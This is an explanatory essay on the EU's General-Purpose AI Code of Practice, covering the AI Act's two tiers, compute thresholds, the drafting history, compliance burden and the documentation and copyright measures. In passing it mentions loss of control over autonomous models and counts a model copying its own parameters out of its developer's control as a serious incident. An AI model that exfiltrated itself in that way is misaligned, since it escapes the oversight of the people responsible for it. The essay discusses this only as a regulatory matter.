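# Compliance burden and safety duties in codes of practice for general-purpose AI

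## What the law requires of general-purpose AI models, and what a code of practice adds

A code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of measures that AI developers can adopt to show they meet broad legal duties. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") of 10 July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the underlying law, the AI Act of 2024, either way. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

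A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models are the usual examples. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market. A company that builds an AI system, such as a tool for summarising hospital records, on somebody else's model is a downstream provider. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises model providers.

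Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, under rules that depend on what a system is for. The duties in its chapter on general-purpose models attach to the model itself, regardless of how people use it.

### Two tiers of duties

Under Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's current consolidated text, every provider has four duties. It must write technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give downstream providers separate information so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' notices opting out of data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office.

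According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical file includes the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from both documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

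That exemption stops at the upper tier, which consists of models with systemic risk. The term means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. An earlier *General FAQ*, which the Commission issued while experts were still drafting the Code, gave as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation at scale. Providers of these models owe everything in Article 53 and four further duties under Article 55:

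- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

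The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. A provider therefore cannot leave all of its risk assessment until launch.

### How computing power decides the tier

The thresholds are amounts of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. Training a modern model takes an enormous number of them.

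The statute sets no numerical threshold for the lower tier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Officials deliberately kept the test rough so that its conditions would be "simple to check", because many developers have to work out whether the law covers them. The test has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is out of scope, and an unusually capable model below the threshold is in scope.

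The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, shows that the figure rose tenfold, from 10^22 in the draft to 10^23. The Commission explained in a footnote that its examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover. For models between the two figures, the change in most cases removed every duty at once. This is the simplest way to reduce the compliance burden, and it sacrifices little safety if those models really are small academic projects.

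Article 51 of the statute presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore belongs in the upper tier, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as upper-tier.

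Providers can estimate their compute in two ways. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed in actual use. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of that peak, perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They pass 10^23 after about seven hours and 10^25 after about 29 days. The other method uses the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses 10^25 at roughly 17 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so making this estimate is not a demanding part of compliance.

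Which computation counts towards the total matters more than the arithmetic. Computation for evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) is excluded, which is sensible, since extra safety testing could otherwise push a model into a heavier tier. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, the computation used to train the parent is also excluded. A distilled model could therefore gain much of its ability from a parent far above 10^25 and stay below the threshold itself. The law addresses this by letting the Commission designate such a model, but the Commission has to notice it first.

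There seems to be no official count of the companies in each tier. The earlier FAQ referred to "a handful of companies" in the upper tier and put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros. The number of models has grown since. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) relays a figure from the research organisation Epoch AI of more than 30 models above that threshold. Since a large developer usually has several models, a dozen or so companies is a reasonable guess. For the lower tier, one can only estimate from cost. At the same price per operation, a 10^23 FLOP run would cost hundreds of thousands of euros, which a funded start-up could afford, so the tier must include at least dozens of companies.

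The upper threshold is also becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, and that tens more models were likely to cross it within months. The Commission had made no commitment, although an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25. Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models are now reaching the capabilities of 2023 the duties attached to it. The effect on safety depends on whether models that capable remain dangerous once they are no longer the most advanced, which cannot be determined from a count of operations.

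### Why the statute leaves the detail to a code

Article 55 describes each of its duties only briefly. On cybersecurity, it requires "an adequate level" of protection without further detail, so a security engineer cannot tell whether to put the model's parameters on an isolated network or whether good passwords are enough.

There are decent reasons for this. Methods for testing models change within months, while amending an EU regulation takes a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the Parliament and the Council. Developers have much of the practical knowledge, and they can help to write a code but not a statute. The rules on general-purpose models also came late, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them and the Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations.

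Article 56 of the Act leaves the detail to codes of practice. The AI Office encourages and facilitates their drafting, and may invite providers and national authorities to take part, with support from civil society, academics and downstream providers. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It should identify the types of systemic risk and set out how to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. Reporting commitments should reflect differences in company size. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the code proved inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules of its own.

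The earlier FAQ explained that a code should not redefine the Act's terms, change the compute thresholds, or deal with fines and liability. It may commit companies to document and report additional information and to involve outside parties, so far as this is necessary for them to comply effectively. Much of the argument about burden is over what counts as "necessary". A developer can see a commitment to outside testing as a new obligation that no legislature voted for, while a safety researcher can see it as the least that "state of the art" could mean.

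### Three routes to compliance

Providers in both tiers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or a harmonised standard, or by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means".

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. It has the strongest legal effect, a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard counts as compliant, to the extent that the standard covers the duty, unless someone shows otherwise. This route does not yet exist for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. The process has been slow for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. The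 Commission made its request in May 2023, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. At that pace, a standard requested today would appear in 2030.

The Code fills the gap, but its legal effect is weaker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they give no presumption of conformity. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office may still find that the provider falls short.

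A company that wants neither must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. It adds that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. A company that refuses to sign the Code is therefore still likely to measure itself against it, so the text matters for non-signatories too.

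### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties were binding in the first year, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the amendments of that summer did not postpone the duties on models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

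The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €3 billion. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is three quarters of the annual turnover of a €20 million start-up.

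### Two kinds of compliance cost

Complaints about "compliance burden" usually run together two costs that behave differently.

Administrative burden is the cost of producing, keeping and handing over information because a rule requires it. It includes the hours a developer's staff spend tracing where each training dataset came from, estimating the energy that a training run consumed, writing this up and revising the file for the next version. Substantive compliance cost is the cost of changing what the company does because a rule requires it, such as hiring biologists to spend three weeks trying to extract weapons advice from the model, then delaying the release to fix what they found. In both cases only the extra effort counts, so a log that the engineers would have kept anyway is not a cost of the law.

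Regulators can reduce paperwork without reducing the substantive work of compliance, or the reverse, and the Commission has done both. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become a provider itself (the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute) need only document its own changes and new training data. This cuts paperwork and loses very little information, because the original provider's documentation covers the rest. The relief for models that were on the market before August 2025 reduces substantive work but adds slightly to the paperwork. Their providers need not retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" material, where that is impossible or the information would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and training summary.

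Some paperwork cannot be cut without weakening safety, because the regulator can see some risks only through the documents that companies must write. Incident reporting is the clearest example. The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, as it does a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. Writing the report is purely administrative work that takes some hours and does not itself make the model more secure. But the AI Office has no inspectors in the laboratories, although Hungary has proposed sending some, and if the company does not report a theft, the Office may learn of it only when the stolen model turns up somewhere else.

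Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that these decisions shape how safe a model is, yet no one compels providers to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would mean more documentation.

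The Commission may now run its own evaluations, which makes it less dependent on what companies write. But officials still have to choose which models to examine and for which dangers, and they will base those choices largely on the companies' documentation. The Commission says the AI Office asks more questions where it understands less, so a provider that writes thin documentation may later spend some of the hours it saved answering a formal request.

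Still, a document is worth producing only if someone outside the company would act differently because of it. The energy figure in the technical file may serve climate policy, but it is unlikely to lead the AI Office to stop a dangerous release. A record that the biologists ran out of time after two days of their planned three weeks might lead it to do so.

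## From the dispute over model rules in 2023 to the final Code of July 2025

### The compromise of 2023

Developers came close to having no legal duty to write any of these documents. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing statutory duties for foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. They wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would write a model card, a short document describing how a model works, what it can do and its limits. Companies would face no penalties at first, though the EU could add some later if they broke their codes.

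France and Germany had an industrial motive for opposing duties on foundation models. Their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with the American laboratories and lobbied against the duties. But the argument for regulating uses rather than models was reasonable, because people can use the same model to write a wedding speech or to screen job applicants, and the harm depends largely on the use. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for binding duties on foundation models, and supporters of those duties replied, with good reason, that a downstream provider cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model. If the law covered only uses, small companies would be legally responsible for defects that only the large developers could fix.

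The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Parliament got binding duties backed by fines. The three governments kept a reduced form of self-regulation, since companies help write the Article 56 codes of practice on how to comply with those duties.

The Commission's power to impose its own common rules gave companies a reason not to let the drafting fail. Such rules would apply to every provider, including those that had stayed away from the drafting. But the threat was weaker than it looks because, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a legal analysis from the months before the third draft, points out, the Commission did not have to adopt them. If it did nothing, providers would be left with the brief wording of the statute, which some might have preferred.

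### Thirteen experts and about 1,000 participants

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three handled models with systemic risk, covering how to assess the risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage them. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

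Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts it at more than 1,000. Participants included model developers, smaller companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The opening consultation drew 427 written submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336.

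Model providers also had separate workshops. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records one on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The chairs led more of these in later rounds, alongside meetings with national governments and the European Parliament.

The chairs published three drafts before the final text: the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

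| Text | Date | Time for written comments | Commitments for all providers | Commitments for models with systemic risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The first draft used "measures" for what the later texts call commitments. Much of the fall from 22 to 12 came from merging commitments rather than removing their content. Between the second and third drafts, for example, the chairs folded evidence collection into risk analysis, and release decisions into the commitment on whether a risk is acceptable. The third draft also combined five copyright measures into two. External evaluation no longer has its own commitment in the final Code, but signatories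 are still required to do it. Identifying which duties became lighter therefore requires comparing individual provisions.

The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the chairs wanted more time to incorporate comments and make the text legally robust. The final Code came ten weeks after the deadline and only 23 days before the duties began to apply. In his *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, called the schedule "insane" and blamed the Parliament for not starting the process when it passed the Act.

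### Five provisions from draft to draft

The second draft is the most useful for tracing who wanted what, because the chairs added boxes explaining many of their changes. For the third draft and the final text, readers often have to infer where a change came from. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, compares all four texts and concludes that the drafters made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months.

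In the table, the Framework is the document in which a signatory explains how it assesses systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them. The Model Report covers the risks and safeguards of one model.

| Provision | How the wording changed | Who asked for the change | Effect on burden | Effect on safety or information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key performance indicators | First draft: promised, with few details. Second: dozens, many with numerical targets. Third and final: none. | No recorded author. Brundage wanted the most expensive ones scrapped. | Much less measuring and record-keeping. | The AI Office loses a common yardstick; companies have fewer targets to game. |
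| External evaluation | First: assessment by independent experts. Second: required for risks where the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise. Third and final: required before release unless an exemption applies. | Providers wanted it to be voluntary; other participants wanted it to be mandatory and stricter. | Providers pay for outside testing of novel models and avoid it for familiar ones. | Outsiders check novel models, if the provider can find qualified evaluators. |
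| Risks that every provider must assess | First: six. Second: five. Third and final: four, without discrimination. | No recorded author. Civil society groups objected. | One fewer mandatory assessment. | Companies have more discretion over risks to fundamental rights. |
| Due diligence on third-party training data | First: reasonable checks before a contract. Second: assurances from the supplier, plausibility checks and random samples. Third: reasonable efforts to learn whether the supplier's crawlers obeyed opt-outs. Final: no such measure. | No recorded author. Torchio and Goodger describe the third draft's copyright section as a concession to providers. | No supplier checks under the Code. | Rightsholders lose a safeguard for data that somebody else collected. |
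| Public disclosure | Second: publish the Framework and Model Reports, or a similar document, with redactions. Third: publish information where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Final: publish summaries where necessary. | Providers, who called publication of Model Reports overly burdensome. | Less editing and less exposure of trade secrets. | Outside researchers see less of the evidence. |

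The performance indicators varied greatly in quality. Some had real safety content, such as the second draft's target that at least half of the evaluations behind a company's findings on the highest tier of risk should have been reproduced, so that results would not rest on a single run. Others were paperwork, such as a list of the standard-setting meetings the company had attended. One indicator was that a company's review of its own Framework should "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded companies for reviewing themselves favorably.

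The draft's target of 80% "state-of-the-art" evaluations was hard to measure. The draft defined the term as what a majority of AI safety researchers would accept as among the best methods, but nobody polls researchers on this. A company could also raise its percentage by dropping a few older tests that were still informative. In the third draft, the chairs dropped every indicator and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. That saved companies a good deal of measurement, but the AI Office now has to judge the quality of testing by reading what companies write. The change also removed the reproduction target, which was worth keeping.

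Providers wanted external evaluation to be voluntary because, they said, there were too few qualified evaluators, the testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and it might turn into a system of approval before release. The chairs answered each objection in the second draft. A provider did not need an outside assessment of a risk if it had the expertise to do the assessment itself and could show that the new model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. It could also disagree with the outside assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in the Model Report.

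To ease fears that companies would need prior approval, the chairs made the Model Report due when the model goes on the market, and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. This concession weakens safety more than the exemptions do. If an outside tester finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the AI Office may not learn of it until the day of release. Torchio and Goodger make the same criticism of the final Code and want companies to share interim reports before release. These reports would add some paperwork, but companies have to do the underlying testing anyway.

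The clearest removal was the duty to check third-party datasets. The second draft called for reasonable efforts, but not a check of every work: providers would get assurances from the supplier about copyright and lawful access, consider whether they were plausible and, where they were missing, examine the dataset's description and some random samples. This would take a few days for an ordinary dataset, but would be a noticeable burden for a developer that uses hundreds. The third draft reduced the inquiry to whether the supplier's crawlers had respected opt-outs. The final Code has no equivalent, though providers must still comply with copyright law.

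Disclosure requirements shrank more gradually. In the second draft, the chairs responded to complaints about burden by allowing companies to remove commercially sensitive information and by accepting model cards or system cards, which many developers publish anyway, in place of the Model Reports. The substitution was sensible and lost little, since a second document with the same content helps nobody. The third draft went further by requiring publication only when "necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company makes that judgement first.

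Some provisions became more demanding because participants asked for more concrete safeguards. In response, the second draft set the "adequate" cybersecurity required by Article 55 at SL3, the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Under the draft, this meant protection against well-resourced non-state attackers, including the company's own staff. It listed encryption of stored parameters, background checks, and a register of every device holding a copy of the parameters. Reaching SL3 would be expensive for a company with weak security, but its engineers would have a clearer idea of what to build.

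### Were the drafts too demanding?

Companies complained most often that the drafts went beyond the Act. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's public register, welcomed the improved transparency section but called other provisions "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements" or unsuited to what the industry could yet deliver. It also argued that companies have a limited number of people working on risk, so useless procedures leave them less time to find dangerous behaviour.

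The companies had a point about the law on external evaluation. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not say who should do it. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The chairs relied on this recital when they limited the commitment to certain cases. The recital permits a code to call for outside testing but does not require it for every novel model. The safety argument for going further is that a company testing its own product before a planned launch has a financial reason to end the tests early.

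*The AI Act's GPAI Code* rejects the premise of the dispute, arguing that a code can collect good practice and record promises beyond the legal minimum, as well as translate legal duties into technical detail. It suggests protecting those extra promises from enforcement, for instance through a "safe harbour" for companies that try in good faith to keep them. That would make signing less risky, but companies had made voluntary safety promises before the Code existed, and an unenforceable promise in the Code would add little to them.

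Brundage thought most of the second draft was feasible for large companies. He estimated that a developer already taking reasonable steps to assess and reduce major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer. This was an informed guess about an unfinished text. A company without a serious safety team would need far more than three people, although most of the cost would be for substantive work that the Act requires anyway.

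He made one exception, for an indicator on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools or training it further. Without this effort, a test may miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find. For the most serious risks, the target was 75% of the engineering hours a company spent on its largest non-safety project. A company with 200 engineers working on its next flagship model would need the equivalent of 150 on elicitation. Brundage said that companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically cut their other work, and he suspected that the drafters had not realised how large a single project could be. The drafters later removed the target along with all the other indicators.

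Brundage worried more about misdirected compliance work than about the total amount. He argued that if staff had to rewrite their system cards in slightly different words for Brussels, they would come to resent safety rules in general. He proposed letting companies reuse public documents. He also suggested that outside assessors might spend a week inside a company every few months and report on what they saw, which would spare its employees some of the paperwork. He doubted that the AI Office could keep commercial secrets safe, and wanted it to ask for less information about training methods and forecasts of future abilities until it could. A collection of every laboratory's forecasts would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service.

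The drafts promised small companies "simplified ways of compliance", but ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, said the third draft provided no tools for this. It cited a measure that required model evaluations to meet a standard comparable to that of a leading scientific journal or conference. A small company that lacked the money or expertise could depart from the measure, but only after notifying the AI Office and agreeing on an alternative. The group pointed out that the draft gave no example of an acceptable alternative. It asked for templates, checklists, duties scaled to company size, and fixed timetables for dealing with the Office.

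The complaint was partly fair. The third draft did include one such tool, a form in which any provider could record its model documentation in a single place. The evaluation standard applied only to models with systemic risk, which few small companies can afford to train. But dropping the indicators had removed some of the concrete relief for small companies. In the second draft, the target share of research hours for exploratory safety work was 10% for large companies and zero for small ones. Small companies were also exempt from documenting several copyright checks. Without these figures, proportionality depended more on negotiation with an office that had little experience of it.

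Some of that relief was not worth defending on safety grounds. Brundage noted that some of the looser targets also applied to providers that only release open-source models. A company can withdraw or change a model it runs on its own servers when something goes wrong, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. It therefore made little sense to expect less testing of open-source models. A small company's limited budget justifies simpler forms and free testing tools, but it does not make the model less dangerous.

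### The argument over fundamental rights

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs moved the automation of AI research under loss of human oversight, which left five risks that every provider had to assess. They put privacy, surveillance, and sexual images made without consent on a separate list of "additional risks for consideration".

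Civil society groups objected to the two lists, and they considered the third draft worse. It moved discrimination to the second list, now titled "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said of a later draft that its safeguards were "considerably diluted" from the first and that it covered a narrower range of risks. Torchio and Goodger report that critics saw the new wording as putting corporate interests ahead of human rights. The critics could also cite the Act itself, which expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk.

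The best reply comes from the same definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. An employer can discriminate with a weak model or a simple scoring formula, so discrimination does not depend on advanced capabilities in the way that help with designing a pathogen does. The chairs also explained in the second draft that they had chosen risks that a model's maker can meaningfully assess. Whether a model disadvantages older applicants may depend on how the employer instructs it and uses the results. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, including recruitment.

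But the chairs had applied these criteria in December 2024 and kept discrimination on the mandatory list. They reasoned, soundly, that a biased model can pass its bias to many products built on it and that no single product developer will see the whole pattern. Reasonable people could apply the same criteria and reach either result. Removing discrimination from the list probably brought companies only modest savings, since many developers already test for bias, but it ended the guarantee that every signatory would do so and report the results to the AI Office.

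The final Code drops the optional list of risks and requires signatories to consider whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic for their model. Torchio and Goodger welcome this as the end of the hierarchy of risks, but part of the hierarchy remains. Signatories must still assess four named risks in every case, and discrimination is not among them. Torchio and Goodger themselves want a future revision to name it.

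### Who made the decisions, and who had their ear

Whether to put discrimination on a mandatory list of risks is a political choice, and so is how much outside testing to require of companies or how well they must protect their models from theft. Critics of the process object that appointed experts made such choices while appearing to fill in technical detail. The AI Office came close to conceding this in a note in the second draft. It explained that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign, so the list of risks might fit better in the Office's own guidelines.

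The procedure also had few rules. Torchio and Goodger point out that a 2012 regulation governs how European standards are made, while no EU law sets out how to draft a code of practice, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion. The Act as adopted in 2024 also allowed the Commission to give an approved code "general validity" across the Union, a term the Act does not define. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares this with the German practice of extending a collective wage agreement to employers that never negotiated it, and warns that a voluntary code could become binding on everyone in the same way.

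The procedure can reasonably be defended, because the elected Parliament and the national governments chose it, and Article 56 expressly gives a code the task of identifying systemic risks. The chairs met representatives of both during the drafting, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board had to assess the result. The main alternative, a harmonised standard, would have moved the same choices to private standards bodies, where companies' employees do much of the work. I would not call the process undemocratic on this evidence, but neither the Parliament nor the Council had a vote on the text. Arguably they should have had one on a list of risks that shapes what every large developer tests for.

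The charge of privileged access is better documented. According to Torchio and Goodger, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in April 2025 that industry had enjoyed special access to Commission meetings and dedicated workshops. The chairs had disclosed the workshops in the drafts, and Article 56 itself gives providers a larger part in the drafting than civil society. There were also practical reasons to meet developers separately, since only they know how long an evaluation takes or which security measures would stop engineers from working, and they may not discuss this in front of competitors and campaigners. But the same meetings let them argue for weaker duties with no one present to contradict them. Publishing minutes would have reduced that problem with little downside.

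Providers also had political support. Torchio and Goodger cite a Bloomberg report from April 2025 that the Trump administration was pressing Europe to abandon the Code. Some companies repeatedly said they might not sign, which was a serious threat because a voluntary code without the largest developers would have achieved little. In early July a group of European companies called for a pause in the Act itself.

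This pressure seems to have partly worked. The disclosure requirements became weaker after providers complained about them, and the checks on third-party data disappeared. External evaluation survived, although providers had argued for making it voluntary and the American government opposed the Code as a whole. Torchio and Goodger also report that whistleblower protection was removed. The final text does drop the separate commitment, but it still includes a promise not to retaliate among its examples of a healthy risk culture. Torchio and Goodger judge the Code an acceptable compromise and the process mostly well managed.

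Their more serious criticism concerns the final months of drafting. Experts in the working groups reported a marked decline in openness from around the time of the third draft. The chairs published no further draft between 11 March and 10 July 2025, and the public had no chance to comment on the final wording. The final Code omits the remaining check on third-party data, and the published texts do not record who asked for its removal.

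## The final text: documentation and copyright duties for all providers

Two commitments in the final Code apply to general-purpose AI models of every size, one on documentation and one on copyright. The documentation commitment, in the Transparency chapter of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), has three measures. First, a signatory must complete its documentation by the time it places the model on the market, keep it up to date, and retain old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. Second, it must share the relevant parts with downstream providers and, on request, with the AI Office. Third, it must check the documents for accuracy and protect them from accidental changes.

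### The Model Documentation Form

The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form. Signatories may use another format, but they must record everything the Form covers.

| Kind of entry | What the AI Office can request | What downstream providers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, release dates, any earlier model it builds on, proof of authenticity | The same, without the proof of authenticity |
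| Architecture and size | Architecture, main design choices, types of input and output, number of parameters to two significant figures | Architecture, types of input and output, and a size range, such as 5 to 15 billion parameters |
| Distribution and licence | Where and how people can get the model, and its licences | The channels open to them and the type of licence |
| Permitted uses | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of product | The same, plus integration instructions and the hardware and software needed |
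| Training process | Main stages, techniques, and the reasons for key choices | Nothing |
| Training data | Types, sources, amount, how the company obtained, selected and cleaned it, and any measures against unsuitable or biased data | Types, broad categories of source, and cleaning methods |
| Computing power | Training time, total operations, and how the company estimated them | Nothing |
| Energy | Electricity used in training, and the computation needed for a sample task | Nothing |

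Downstream providers should get their entries without asking. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The model provider normally has 14 days to answer and may protect its trade secrets.

The AI Office receives information from the Form only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only the items the Office strictly needs at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, and some of the figures they receive are less precise. For computing power, they receive only the order of magnitude.

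The Form allocates some information oddly. The proof of authenticity can be a secure hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The Form does not entitle downstream providers to this hash, even though they are the ones who might install a tampered copy.

The Form is fairly short. Many entries are tick-boxes or single figures, and the recommended lengths for the written ones add up to about 3,000 words. Several entries require the company to describe its measures, "if any", so a company that never screened its training data for child sexual abuse material can say so and still complete the Form. The burden is therefore almost entirely administrative.

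### The five copyright measures

A 2019 EU directive lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholders have not opted out. How far this exception covers AI training is still unsettled. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), written by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice in a case between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google, found that training involves copying protected works. But it considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

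The Copyright chapter leaves such questions to the courts and warns that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. Its five measures are:

- Signatories write a copyright policy in a single document, follow it, and make particular staff responsible for it.
- Their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
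- The crawlers must obey machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes.
- Signatories take "appropriate and proportionate" technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models only have to warn users about such uses.
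- Signatories name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is plainly unfounded or repeats an earlier one.

The opt-out measure names one protocol, robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Providers can follow it with little effort, since ordinary crawling software can already read the file. But it works only for people who control the website. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site cannot edit the newspaper's file, and would need an opt-out inside the image.

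Signatories must respect other opt-out protocols only if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The Commission opened a consultation on these protocols on 1 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Launches Consultations on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions*. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology industry blog, Wham (2026) objected that requiring ineffective opt-outs would make AI development harder and more expensive, and called for international standards instead.

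That concern is reasonable if every sector invents its own signal and developers have to check for all of them. A short agreed list would be much less of a burden. Without one, the photographer has no signal that a signatory has promised to detect. Her opt-out may still be valid in law, so a company could comply fully with the Code and still infringe her rights.

The lawful-access and opt-out measures cover only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf, not ready-made datasets that somebody else collected.

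### The public summary of training content

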